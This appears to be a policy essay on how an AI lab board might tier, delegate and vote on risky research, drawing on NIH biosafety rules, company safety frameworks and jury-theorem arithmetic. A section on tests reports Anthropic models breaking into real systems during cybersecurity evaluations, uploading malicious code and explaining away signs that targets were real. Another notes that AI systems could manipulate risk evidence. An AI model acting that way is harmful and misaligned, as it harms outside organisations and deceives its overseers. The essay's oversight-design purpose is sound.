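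### Reversibility, reach and uncertainty

The reversibility test sorts research by what the organisation could restore if it regretted the decision a week later. It distinguishes a training run that staff can delete from a release of weights that strangers can copy. The test works less well when an action can be reversed but its effects cannot. In one case from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model uploaded malicious code to a public software library during an evaluation. The library removed the code after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

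Reach covers the networks, accounts, money and people that a model can affect. A weaker model with a company's passwords may be more dangerous than a stronger one on an isolated machine, and only this test would show the difference. Reach should also include publications, because a paper on a better training method could reduce the computation everyone else needs, even if the research itself used very little and involved no dangerous model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold. This is partly why they favor restricting research as well as large training runs.

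This test's weakness is that the people filling in the form describe the reach they intended, while a model's actual reach depends on how someone has set up the network.

Uncertainty should be a separate test. Two projects may look equally risky on a best guess, but one may be a routine variation on past work while the other has a small chance of something much worse. Asking for a range of outcomes reveals this difference. Uncertainty should send a project to the board only if it concerns a serious outcome that the reviewer can name, because all research is somewhat uncertain and the board would otherwise have to review every project.

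An organisation then has to combine the results. Using the highest tier that any single test indicates is safer than adding up points, because in a total, a low score for a tiny computing budget could offset a high score for live access to a bank account.

### Four checkpoints in the life of one model

A project's risk changes as it goes along. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that loss of control becomes more likely as a model grows more powerful and receives more permissions. She proposes four *checkpoints*, which a project may not pass until the board has accepted a safety case by supermajority:

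1. **Before pre-training**, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The plans are final but the computation has not begun.
2. **After pre-training** and before post-training, the later stage that improves particular skills and adds safety features.
3. **Before internal deployment**, when staff want to use the model for their own research. The board could approve some uses and refuse others.
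4. **Before each expansion of permissions**, such as access to new systems, data or computing resources.

Requests for new permissions would come up far more often than the others, since an AI agent might need several new tools in a week. If every request required a supermajority, the board would soon face the overload that tiers are supposed to prevent. Permissions therefore need their own tiers. Read-only access to an internal code library could stay in a low tier, while the ability to spend money or contact outsiders could go to the board.

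None of the four checkpoints specifically covers testing for dangerous capabilities, which can happen before anyone uses the model internally. A hacking test may give the model new tools and a network connection. That arguably counts as an expansion of permissions, but a team that sees the work as "just testing" might not apply for the expansion.

Between checkpoints, Hastings-Woodhouse would have technical teams report at regular intervals, each time effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of the specified capabilities. These reports could show that a project belongs in a higher tier before it reaches the next checkpoint.

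### A working example from biology

The most developed precedent is a set of guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. The guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have joined together or made in the laboratory. They state which experiments each research institution's Institutional Biosafety Committee may approve by itself.

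Kennesaw State University's *Classification Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* lists six categories, which correspond to five levels of approval. The examples in the table draw on guidance from UTHealth Houston, Middle Tennessee State University (2026) and the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

| What the researcher needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Approval from the NIH director and the local committee | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and this could make a disease harder to control |
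| Approval from an NIH office and the local committee | Making DNA that contains genes for extremely potent toxins |
| Approval from the local committee | Transferring modified genes into human participants |
| Notice to the local committee when work begins | Some experiments with genetically modified plants |
| Nothing under the guidelines | Buying genetically modified rodents that need only basic containment |

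The local committee also reviews experiments that need the NIH director's approval, so the most dangerous work must pass two separate reviews. Most of the categories describe a type of experiment in enough detail that a researcher can look it up, but NIH (2024) says that the local committee must approve both the risk assessment and the containment level for the experiments it reviews. That level can be higher or lower than the usual one for the organism.

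Kennesaw State requires researchers to register even exempt experiments with its committee, which gives the committee a chance to spot a mistake. An AI organisation could copy this with little effort by keeping a searchable list of everything in its lowest tier.

According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an organisation that receives NIH support for this kind of research must follow the NIH guidelines in all such projects, including those that others fund. The rule does not cover private laboratories without NIH support. An AI licensing scheme that applied only to recipients of public funding would have a similar gap, since companies pay for most frontier research themselves.

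### What changed in 2025 and 2026

NIH is now replacing the guidelines. It released a draft policy in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final version for the autumn. NIH's table of the main differences, which it warns is incomplete, lists no change to the experiments that need the director's approval (NIH, 2026).

The draft would cover far more research, including work with unmodified disease-causing organisms. It would no longer cover genetically modified plants unless they pose a risk to human health. To handle the extra work, it would let one committee member, or a small group, approve certain low-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, which the current guidelines forbid.

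The draft would also change who can relax safety precautions. Local committees now need NIH approval before lowering the containment level of any project. Under the draft, they could decide for themselves on organisms in Risk Group 2, which cause treatable and rarely serious disease. NIH would still decide the first request for each of the more dangerous organisms in groups 3 and 4, but once it had approved an organism for lower containment, local committees could approve later requests for it.

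A board could adopt the same method, deciding the first few cases of a new kind and then passing similar ones to a lower tier. With AI, the lower tier's permission to decide those cases should lapse when a substantially more capable model arrives. AISI's experience with internet access shows what can happen when a judgement based on older models stays in force after newer ones arrive.

Research that could make pathogens more dangerous falls under a separate policy. An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed in July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while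 the new policy looks at the possible consequences of the work.

It names seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Research that seeks one of them, or has a substantial risk of achieving it, cannot receive federal money if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. If a project only *might* produce such an outcome, an independent body must first review it to make sure it does not belong in the prohibited class. This tier for uncertain cases is limited as suggested above, because it covers only doubts about a listed outcome with serious consequences.

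The suspension lasts until federal agencies have issued their own instructions and the review process is in place. The agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write the instructions. The policy does not yet stop privately funded research, and doing so would require further legislation or regulation.

A test based on consequences can catch a danger that nobody thought to list, but it relies much more on the judgement of the person applying it, so it matters more who that person is.

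### Who should classify

The researchers know the project best, and they also have the most to gain from a low classification. They might deliberately play down the risk, but teams probably more often underestimate what could go wrong because they are used to their own work.

Under the new pathogen policy, the lead scientist must state in writing, before applying for federal money, whether the project meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it. If the project may be dangerous, a committee of at least five people with no conflict of interest helps assess it before it goes to the independent body.

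These checks are thorough once somebody has raised a concern, but weaker when the scientist has wrongly answered "no". The independent body may audit up to 25% of "no" answers each year. Even if it audited the full 25% at random and recognised every mistake it saw, a wrong answer would have a 75% chance of being missed. The policy also sets penalties for dangerous work that a researcher failed to recognise and report, including up to five years without federal life-science funding.

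An AI organisation could reasonably have the project team supply the facts and someone outside the team choose the tier. Whoever chooses the tier should not report to anyone whose deadline depends on the choice. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and that team would be a natural choice for this role. The internal auditors could then check a random sample of projects in the lowest tier, which nobody else is likely to review.

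The classification also has to be reviewed as the project changes. The University of Oregon tells its scientists to notify the biosafety officer of any change in their research and to wait for approval before starting the new work. If federally funded research unexpectedly begins to look like prohibited gain-of-function work, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

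### Splitting a project to avoid review

Any numerical limit gives people a reason to stay just below it. The MIRI treaty would ban improving an existing model with 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP of further training, but a developer could divide the work into twelve runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each starting from the model the last one produced. Each run would be below 10²² FLOP, so it would need no approval. Sixteen H100 chips could finish all twelve in about 11 weeks.

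The treaty deals more directly with splitting up hardware, banning countries from breaking up or hiding clusters of chips to avoid monitoring and from rotating unmonitored chips among sites. But its limits on training apply to each run, and it defines a run as "any computational process" that optimises a model, which leaves room to argue about whether the twelve runs count as one.

A simple remedy is to add up all the computation used to train a model, across every run and developer. The organisation could also count the computation used to train any larger model that served as its teacher. That would catch distillation, but it would also put many harmless small models in a high tier, so it may work better as a reason for closer review than as an automatic limit.

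A team can split a project into smaller requests even when it involves no training. It might ask to give a model access to a web browser one week, an email account the next and a payment card the week after. Each request may look minor on its own, so the classifier should judge the full set of permissions the model would have after the change.

### Work that seems safe because it is a test

A cybersecurity test may not belong in the lowest tier, even if its purpose is safety and its targets are fictional. In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during such tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected because of a configuration error that neither company knew about. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards that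 Anthropic puts on its released products.

To catch this, someone needed to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before the model started. A checkpoint for new permissions would not have worked, since nobody thought they were granting any. If a project gets a low tier because it is sealed off, someone outside the project should first confirm that it is.

In its July account, Anthropic acknowledged that an environment with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk" but concluded that such environments increasingly need the same security standards as its other systems. It also described the incidents known at the time as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models.

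Anthropic changed that assessment in September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It judged that the models had acted recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic had not expected misbehaviour this severe from its checks before release. It also missed one incident, from January, in its first search and did not find it until August.

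This supports treating low capability-test scores with caution. It also suggests that a test designed to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities should start in the tier that would apply if the model used those abilities on real targets. The test can move down once someone has verified the containment. Routine tests of spelling or arithmetic, for example, would not need this treatment.

### Doubtful cases and appeals

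Some projects will still fall between two tiers. A workable rule is to place them in the higher tier until someone outside the team moves them down and records the reason. The higher tier is the safer default because the board may never learn about a project placed too low, while one placed too high only takes up the board's time with an unnecessary review.

Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious-disease experts fear the new US restrictions could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. Restrictions on AI research could hinder safety work in the same way, because studying a dangerous capability often means working with a model that has it.

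A deadline for the classifier would limit the damage. The independent body for pathogen research should, where practicable, finish its review within 90 days, which is probably too slow for AI. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by about half in that time. A week or two should be enough to choose a tier, since the classifier only has to decide who will judge the project. If the classifier misses the deadline, the project should stay in the higher tier and go to the people who decide cases there.

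There should also be a way to challenge the result. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a process for technical disagreements modelled on the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, hears the case. The complainant can remain anonymous by having a representative speak for them, and can appeal the panel's decision.

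She designed this panel for staff with safety concerns, but it could also hear appeals from project leaders who think their tier is too high and from any member of staff who thinks a project's tier is too low. Appeals for a higher tier are likely to be rarer, because an engineer has little to gain personally from reporting that a colleague's project is dangerous, which is why the anonymity matters. During any appeal, the project should follow the rules of the higher tier. Otherwise the team could finish the disputed work before the panel reached a decision.

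## What an executive director can decide alone

Most requests will fall in the lowest tier, where the executive director can approve them without a vote. The designer has to decide how much that tier may include and what the board can do if it disagrees with a decision. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, because their chief executives already decide alone, or nearly alone, on matters far riskier than a debugging run.

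### Reasons to delegate

If a training run starts to fail at night, thousands of chips do useless work until somebody decides whether to change the settings. A director can decide within the hour, but nine part-time board members can't meet that quickly.

The number of requests is another reason to let the director decide some of them alone. If the organisation receives 200 requests a month and each takes half an hour to read, every board member would spend 100 hours a month reading before any discussion. If the director handled 190 of the requests, each member could spend ten hours on each of the remaining ten.

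The director is also closer to the technical facts. In the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that it decided in 2024 against having its board approve safety tests in advance because the most accurate tests changed too often. The board would have ended up approving out-of-date tests.

A single decision-maker is also easier to hold responsible. When nine people vote, each can assume that someone else has checked the difficult part of the file.

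### Reasons to hold back

Directors usually gain from progress, in money or reputation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders, who include its chief executive, owns about 240 million shares. At the offer price of $83, each stake is worth roughly $20 billion. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each with about $4 billion whose value depends on the company's performance. A board should assume that its director feels the harm from delay more keenly than the harm an accident would do to strangers, though these holdings don't prove that anyone has cut corners.

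The executive director also controls much of what the board hears. Schuett and colleagues point out that many company board members work part-time and depend on management for information. These members may therefore never learn of a decision they would have wanted to stop.

When a director decides alone, no one else can catch a mistake caused by fatigue, government pressure or misleading results from a model's tests. If the director misses one serious flaw in ten, adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate would cut the share that both miss to one in a hundred, provided their errors are independent. Their errors are seldom independent when both read the same file, so the second reviewer needs separate access to the evidence.

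### The delegation problem

Political scientists describe delegation as a relation between a *principal*, who holds the authority, and an *agent*, who uses it. Here the board is the principal and the director is the agent. Problems arise because the agent knows more than the principal and wants something slightly different. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, finds both problems in American administrative law. Congress often creates an expert agency because it does not understand a field well enough to regulate it, and the same lack of understanding makes it hard for Congress to check the agency's work.

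An invented example shows how the two difficulties trade off. Suppose a model needs a period of testing before it may use the internet, and the right length is equally likely to be 4, 8 or 12 weeks. The board cannot tell which, so if it decides alone it always orders 8. The director knows the right length but is in a hurry and always stops early. The last column gives the average squared error, so missing by four weeks counts four times as much as missing by two.

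| Who sets the testing time | Weeks chosen if 4 are needed | If 8 are needed | If 12 are needed | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board alone | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10.7 |
| Director who stops 2 weeks early | 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Director who stops 4 weeks early | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| The same director, with a minimum of 6 weeks | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

In this model, letting the director decide without limits works better than leaving the decision to an uninformed board if the square of the director's bias is smaller than the variance of the board's uncertainty, which is 10.7 here. A slightly hasty director meets that condition, but a very hasty one does not. Requiring at least six weeks of testing makes even the very hasty director a better choice than the board alone, because it rules out the worst shortcuts while letting the director apply some of what they know. Counting too little testing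 as twice as bad as too much changes the figures but not the ranking of the options.

In practice a board doesn't know how biased its director is. Administrative law has dealt with this problem for decades, and Caputo describes several of its solutions. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance. Agencies must give their true reasons, not plausible ones invented later. A court can then check whether the agency considered the whole record, even if the judges could not have made the technical decision themselves. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of the laws that empower them. Under an equivalent rule, a laboratory's director would not have the last word on what the board has delegated.

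Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and the comparison is imperfect because an agency that ignores the law can be taken to court, while a board may have nobody outside the organisation to enforce its rules.

### Who decides at the leading companies

Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. Under the version in force since July 2026, staff experts write a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board.

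As an exception, the board and the trust must both approve the report if *marginal risk* plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that Anthropic adds little danger because other companies' models already pose it. The exception is close to a higher tier, but it depends on the kind of argument rather than the size of the danger. The two executives could approve a very dangerous model themselves if they defended it by citing its safeguards, but they would have to send a less dangerous one to the board if they defended it by pointing to rivals. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation, presumably including whether the argument plays a "major role". If so, one of the two executives decides whether the board and the trust must approve the report.

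The policy does not specify who appoints the officer or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If both must agree, the officer has a veto, but a chief executive who can replace the officer may be able to overcome that veto by appointing someone else.

The executives used to work under a firmer limit. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the policy's first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has committed to delay only in particular situations, such as when it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, though it remains free to pause in others. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument is serious, but the change leaves much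 more to the judgement of the two people who decide.

Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The timing weakens this check, because reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, and the executives have normally made their decision by then. Anthropic says it is working towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust see the report.

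### Anthropic's board after the share offering

Anthropic designed the trust so that its five trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public in November, confirms that the trust elects a majority of the directors. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven, one of them subject to a further approval, and that a general shareholder vote fills the other three seats. The co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of that general vote, so they can fill the three seats themselves. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, as Lichtenberg explains.

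A full board of seven needs four votes to reverse a decision by the chief executive. If the three founder-elected directors, who may include the chief executive, support the decision, all four directors chosen by the trust must vote to reverse it.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the company in early October, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant and the charter let the chief executive break ties. With that seat empty, the chief executive could have won a three-to-three vote on one of their own decisions. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before the offering, so that rule may have changed. Any organisation can avoid this problem by barring the director from voting or breaking ties on the director's own decisions.

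The trust's majority may not be final either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal experts reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions.

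The committee's power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and agreed terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under those terms, the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, which lets it overrule the chief executive on releases. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not take a seat on the company's board. It is unclear how much the committee uses its power, because Kolter declined in November 2025 to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped a release.

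Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that reaches a warning threshold needs a response plan, which "appropriate" internal governance bodies review and approve. The framework lists three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so an outsider cannot tell which of them has to approve the plan.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
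|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 policy | Staff experts, through the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The board, through its general authority over the chief executive |
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework and October 2025 terms | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, or the Safety and Security Committee for a release |
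| Google DeepMind, February 2025 framework | Staff, through a response plan | One or more internal councils | Nobody named |

### How the companies' rules score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, using a standard taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. One researcher first scored governance and another scored the other three areas, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments.

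Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

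These scores measure what companies promise in one type of document, so a company could score badly despite careful private habits, or score well while breaking its promises. A 0% means that an outsider reading the framework cannot identify an executive whose job is to say no to the chief executive, but the company may still have a risk officer. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and the researchers scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, before the company rewrote it.

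The low scores on governance are probably the easiest to fix, because steps such as appointing a risk officer need no scientific breakthrough. A company that copied the best provision among its peers on each point would score 75% for governance, compared with a median of 20%. Doing the same for risk analysis would score only 39%, because no company does it well yet.

### OpenAI, November 2023

A board can have full formal power over its director and still lose a dispute with them. In 2023, a non-profit board of six controlled OpenAI and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed him and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board. They gave little public explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned the same day.

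Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no vote on the board. It offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Many employees expected to sell shares in a deal that the crisis had put in doubt. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new three-member board that kept only one of the old directors.

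The dispute is weaker evidence about safety decisions than people often assume. The law firm WilmerHale investigated it for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm blamed a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their authority in removing Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. It also noted that they acted quickly, without warning the main people affected or giving Altman a chance to respond.

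The episode does show how little a board can be told. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, no voting rule could have helped, because the directors had no proposal to vote on.

Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024 along with three new directors, and the company strengthened its conflict-of-interest rules and set up a whistleblower hotline. In May, it created the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. He left the committee in September, when it became an oversight body with the power to delay a release.

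Critics doubt that this is enough. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman selected the current board himself and that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on that board. It quotes one critic, Fried, who argues that the directors are no more constrained than in 2023. Fried also worries about the board itself, because he thinks people should judge an arrangement by imagining less agreeable successors in the same seats.

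The most useful design change is to give the board the power to halt a single release. A board that can only dismiss the executive director has to threaten the whole organisation to get its way on one model. Staff who would revolt over losing their leader and their share sale might well accept a month's delay, especially if the board explained it.

### Conditions for safe delegation, with model clauses

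The clauses below are for the board of nine, and their numbers are starting points for negotiation. The clauses limit only the power to approve projects. The director should be able to stop any project at once, whatever its tier.

A ceiling on risk corresponds to the minimum testing time in the example above. It should limit the total risk across projects as well as the risk of each one, because small risks add up. If every approval carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident, and the chances are independent, 100 approvals carry a 9.5% chance of at least one accident. The director must also have no power over the ceiling or the person who assigns the tiers.

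The director may approve a project that the classifier has placed in the lowest tier if the total computation used to train its model stays below one-tenth of the largest total the board has approved. The director may have no more than 20 such projects running at once with access to outside networks. The director may not change these limits, a project's tier, or the classifier's pay and duties. The director may name a human deputy, who is bound by the same limits.

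Tying the limit to a run the board has already approved keeps the runs a director can approve alone behind the frontier. If training methods improve tenfold a year, it would be about a year before a run one-tenth the size could match the model the board examined.

**Written reasons** let a board check a decision that it could not have made itself. The director should write them before the project starts, since it is easy to find good reasons afterwards for a project that went well, and should include staff objections. Anthropic already requires something similar of its executives, who must pass on internal criticism of a Risk Report along with their decision. Anthropic also warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence, so the board needs to know which parts a model wrote.

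Before a project starts, the director signs a record of the work's purpose, its worst plausible outcome, the evidence on both, and every staff objection with the director's answer. The director marks any evidence or analysis that an AI system produced.

Notice to the board should not go through the director. Political scientists compare routine inspection to a police patrol and reliance on complaints to a fire alarm. Relying on complaints takes fewer resources, but staff will not complain if the complaint goes to the person it concerns. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, and at least one board member receives any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The same protection should cover complaints about the director.

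> The head of risk monitoring sends each record to every board member within 24 hours after it is signed. The director may add comments but may not edit or delay it. Any board member may question any staff member in private, and staff may report concerns about the director directly to the board.

**Call-in** is the board's right to take over a decision before it takes effect. It requires a waiting period, so it should cover only the riskier decisions in the director's tier. If it covered all of them, the organization would lose the speed gained by letting the director decide alone.

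Very few members should be needed to call in a decision. If each of the nine members independently has a 20% chance of noticing a particular problem, the chance that at least one notices it is 87%. That falls to 56% for at least two members and 2% for at least five, a majority. Members can alert each other, but the short call-in period leaves little time for this. A mistaken call-in does limited harm because it only delays a project until the board votes, so the main danger is a member who calls in every decision.

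> The director's approval takes effect on signature unless the project has access to outside networks or would use more than half of the director's computation limit. In those cases, it takes effect five working days after the board receives the record. Until then, any board member may call the approval in for a board vote by written notice. The board then meets within seven days, and the project may not start until the board has approved it. The director does not vote. If the board rejects three of a member's call-ins in a quarter, that member needs a second member's signature to make another that quarter.

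**Expiry** protects against a board that stops paying attention, because the director has to ask the board to renew the delegation. Without an end date, a busy board could leave the delegation in place by doing nothing. The MIRI treaty likewise ends its Director-General's urgent changes after 30 days. Like the permission to decide familiar kinds of case, the delegation should also lapse when a much stronger model arrives.

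> This delegation ends after six months, or on the day the organisation first uses a model that exceeds the capability levels listed in the annex, whichever comes first. The board may renew it by vote after reviewing 45 of the director's approvals, chosen at random by the internal auditors, and every approval to which staff objected. If the board does not renew it, all new projects go to the board.

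The sample has to be fairly large to be useful. If one approval in 20 was a mistake that a careful reader would recognise, a random sample of 20 would contain at least one such mistake about 64% of the time. A sample of 45 would raise that to about 90%. Nine members sharing 45 files would read five each.

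## How many board votes to require

Projects beyond the executive director's limits go to the board. The number of votes the board should require depends on how often members misjudge a project and how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal.

### Counting the mistakes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first *jury theorem*, a result about how often groups decide correctly. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is right, and every member independently has the same better-than-even chance of picking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. If each member is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time in a group of three and 2% of the time in a group of nine.

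The same arithmetic works for any threshold. Suppose a project is dangerous, so that each of the nine members has a 20% chance of wrongly voting yes. The chance that exactly *k* of them do so is

C(9, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of nine. For five wrong votes this gives 126 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴, or 1.65%. Adding the chances of six, seven, eight and nine wrong votes brings the total to 1.96%, which is how often a five-vote rule would approve a dangerous project. A safe project fails under the same rule if five or more members wrongly vote no, which is equally likely. Raising the threshold breaks this symmetry.

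| Votes required | Dangerous projects approved | Safe projects refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.31% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 56% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 87% |

Requiring six votes instead of five cuts false approvals to less than a sixth of their previous level, but false refusals rise about fourfold. If seven votes are required, the board approves about one dangerous project in 3,200. Requiring unanimity lowers that rate further, but the board would then refuse almost nine in ten safe projects.

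### From costs to votes

To choose a row of that table, the board needs to know how bad each mistake is. Let *L* be the loss from approving a dangerous project and *G* the gain from approving a safe one, and count a refusal as zero. Approval is worthwhile if the probability of safety times *G* exceeds the probability of danger times *L*, so the odds of safety must be greater than *L*/*G*.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, use Bayes' rule to work out those odds from the votes. Suppose nine in ten of the proposals that reach the board are safe, so the odds before anyone votes are 9 to 1. A member is four times as likely to vote yes on a safe project (80%) as on a dangerous one (20%), so each yes multiplies the odds by four. Each no divides them by four. When every member is equally accurate, their general formula reduces to a simple test.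 The board should approve if

prior odds of safety × 4^(yes − no) > *L*/*G*

A vote of six to three has a margin of three, which gives odds of 9 × 4³, or 576 to 1. A vote of seven to two gives 9 × 4⁵, or 9,216 to 1. If a false approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a sound approval does good, the board needs at least seven votes to approve. Harm-to-benefit ratios of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 require five, six, seven and eight votes respectively.

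The error rates confirm this. If each sound approval earns one point and each false approval loses 1,000, a seven-vote rule gains an average of 63 points over 100 proposals, ten of which are dangerous. A six-vote rule gains 52, an eight-vote rule 39 and a nine-vote rule only 12. A five-vote rule loses 108 points, so refusing every proposal would be better.

Changing one vote from no to yes moves the margin by two and multiplies the odds that the project is sound by 16. A tier should therefore require one more vote for roughly every sixteenfold rise in the harm from approving an unsound project relative to the benefit of approving a sound one. Nobody can estimate that ratio precisely for a new AI model, but an estimate that is off by a factor of two or three will often lead to the same vote requirement. Nine yes votes give odds of about 2.4 million to 1, so if the ratio is higher than that,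 the project should be refused even if all nine members vote for it.

The answer also depends on how many proposals are safe to begin with and how accurate the members are.

| Proposals that are safe | Members' accuracy | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 1,000 | Ratio of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 5 votes | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 50% | 80% | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 99% | 80% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
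| 90% | 70% | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 90% | 90% | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The 80% figure is an assumption. An organisation could estimate its own figure by mixing old or invented safety cases with known flaws into the members' reading.

*Are qualified majority rules special?* also makes the best majority depend on ability and on the starting bias towards the status quo, and adds the size of the body. Size matters because the same percentage gives a bigger margin on a larger body, and the formula above counts only the margin. A unanimous vote on a five-member board, like those of the two US nuclear agencies, has the same margin as a vote of seven to two on a board of nine. In the proposed European laboratory, two-thirds of 33 national members would be 22 votes to 11. The formula would turn that margin into odds of nearly 38 million to 1, which nobody should believe about a frontier AI model.

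The formula goes wrong there because it assumes that every project is either safe or dangerous, and that board members are equally accurate, recognise both kinds equally well and make independent errors. It also assumes that members all want the same outcome and vote for what they believe. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and some of the failures matter a great deal.

The number of votes to require depends partly on whether members recognise safe and dangerous projects equally well. An eager member might approve 95% of safe projects and 35% of dangerous ones, while a cautious member approves 65% and 5%. Both are right 80% of the time when half the projects are safe. At a ratio of 1,000, a board of eager members should require eight votes and a board of cautious members only four, because a cautious member's yes is much stronger evidence that a project is safe.

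Few organisations would let four members out of nine approve a dangerous experiment over the objections of five, but the calculation does show that caution can be counted twice. Hastings-Woodhouse would choose board members for their understanding of catastrophic risk and also require a supermajority. If those members each approved only 65% of safe projects, a seven-vote rule would reject two-thirds of safe projects. It would help to ask members only whether the safety case is sound, and let the voting rule account for the high stakes.

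### One evaluation behind nine votes

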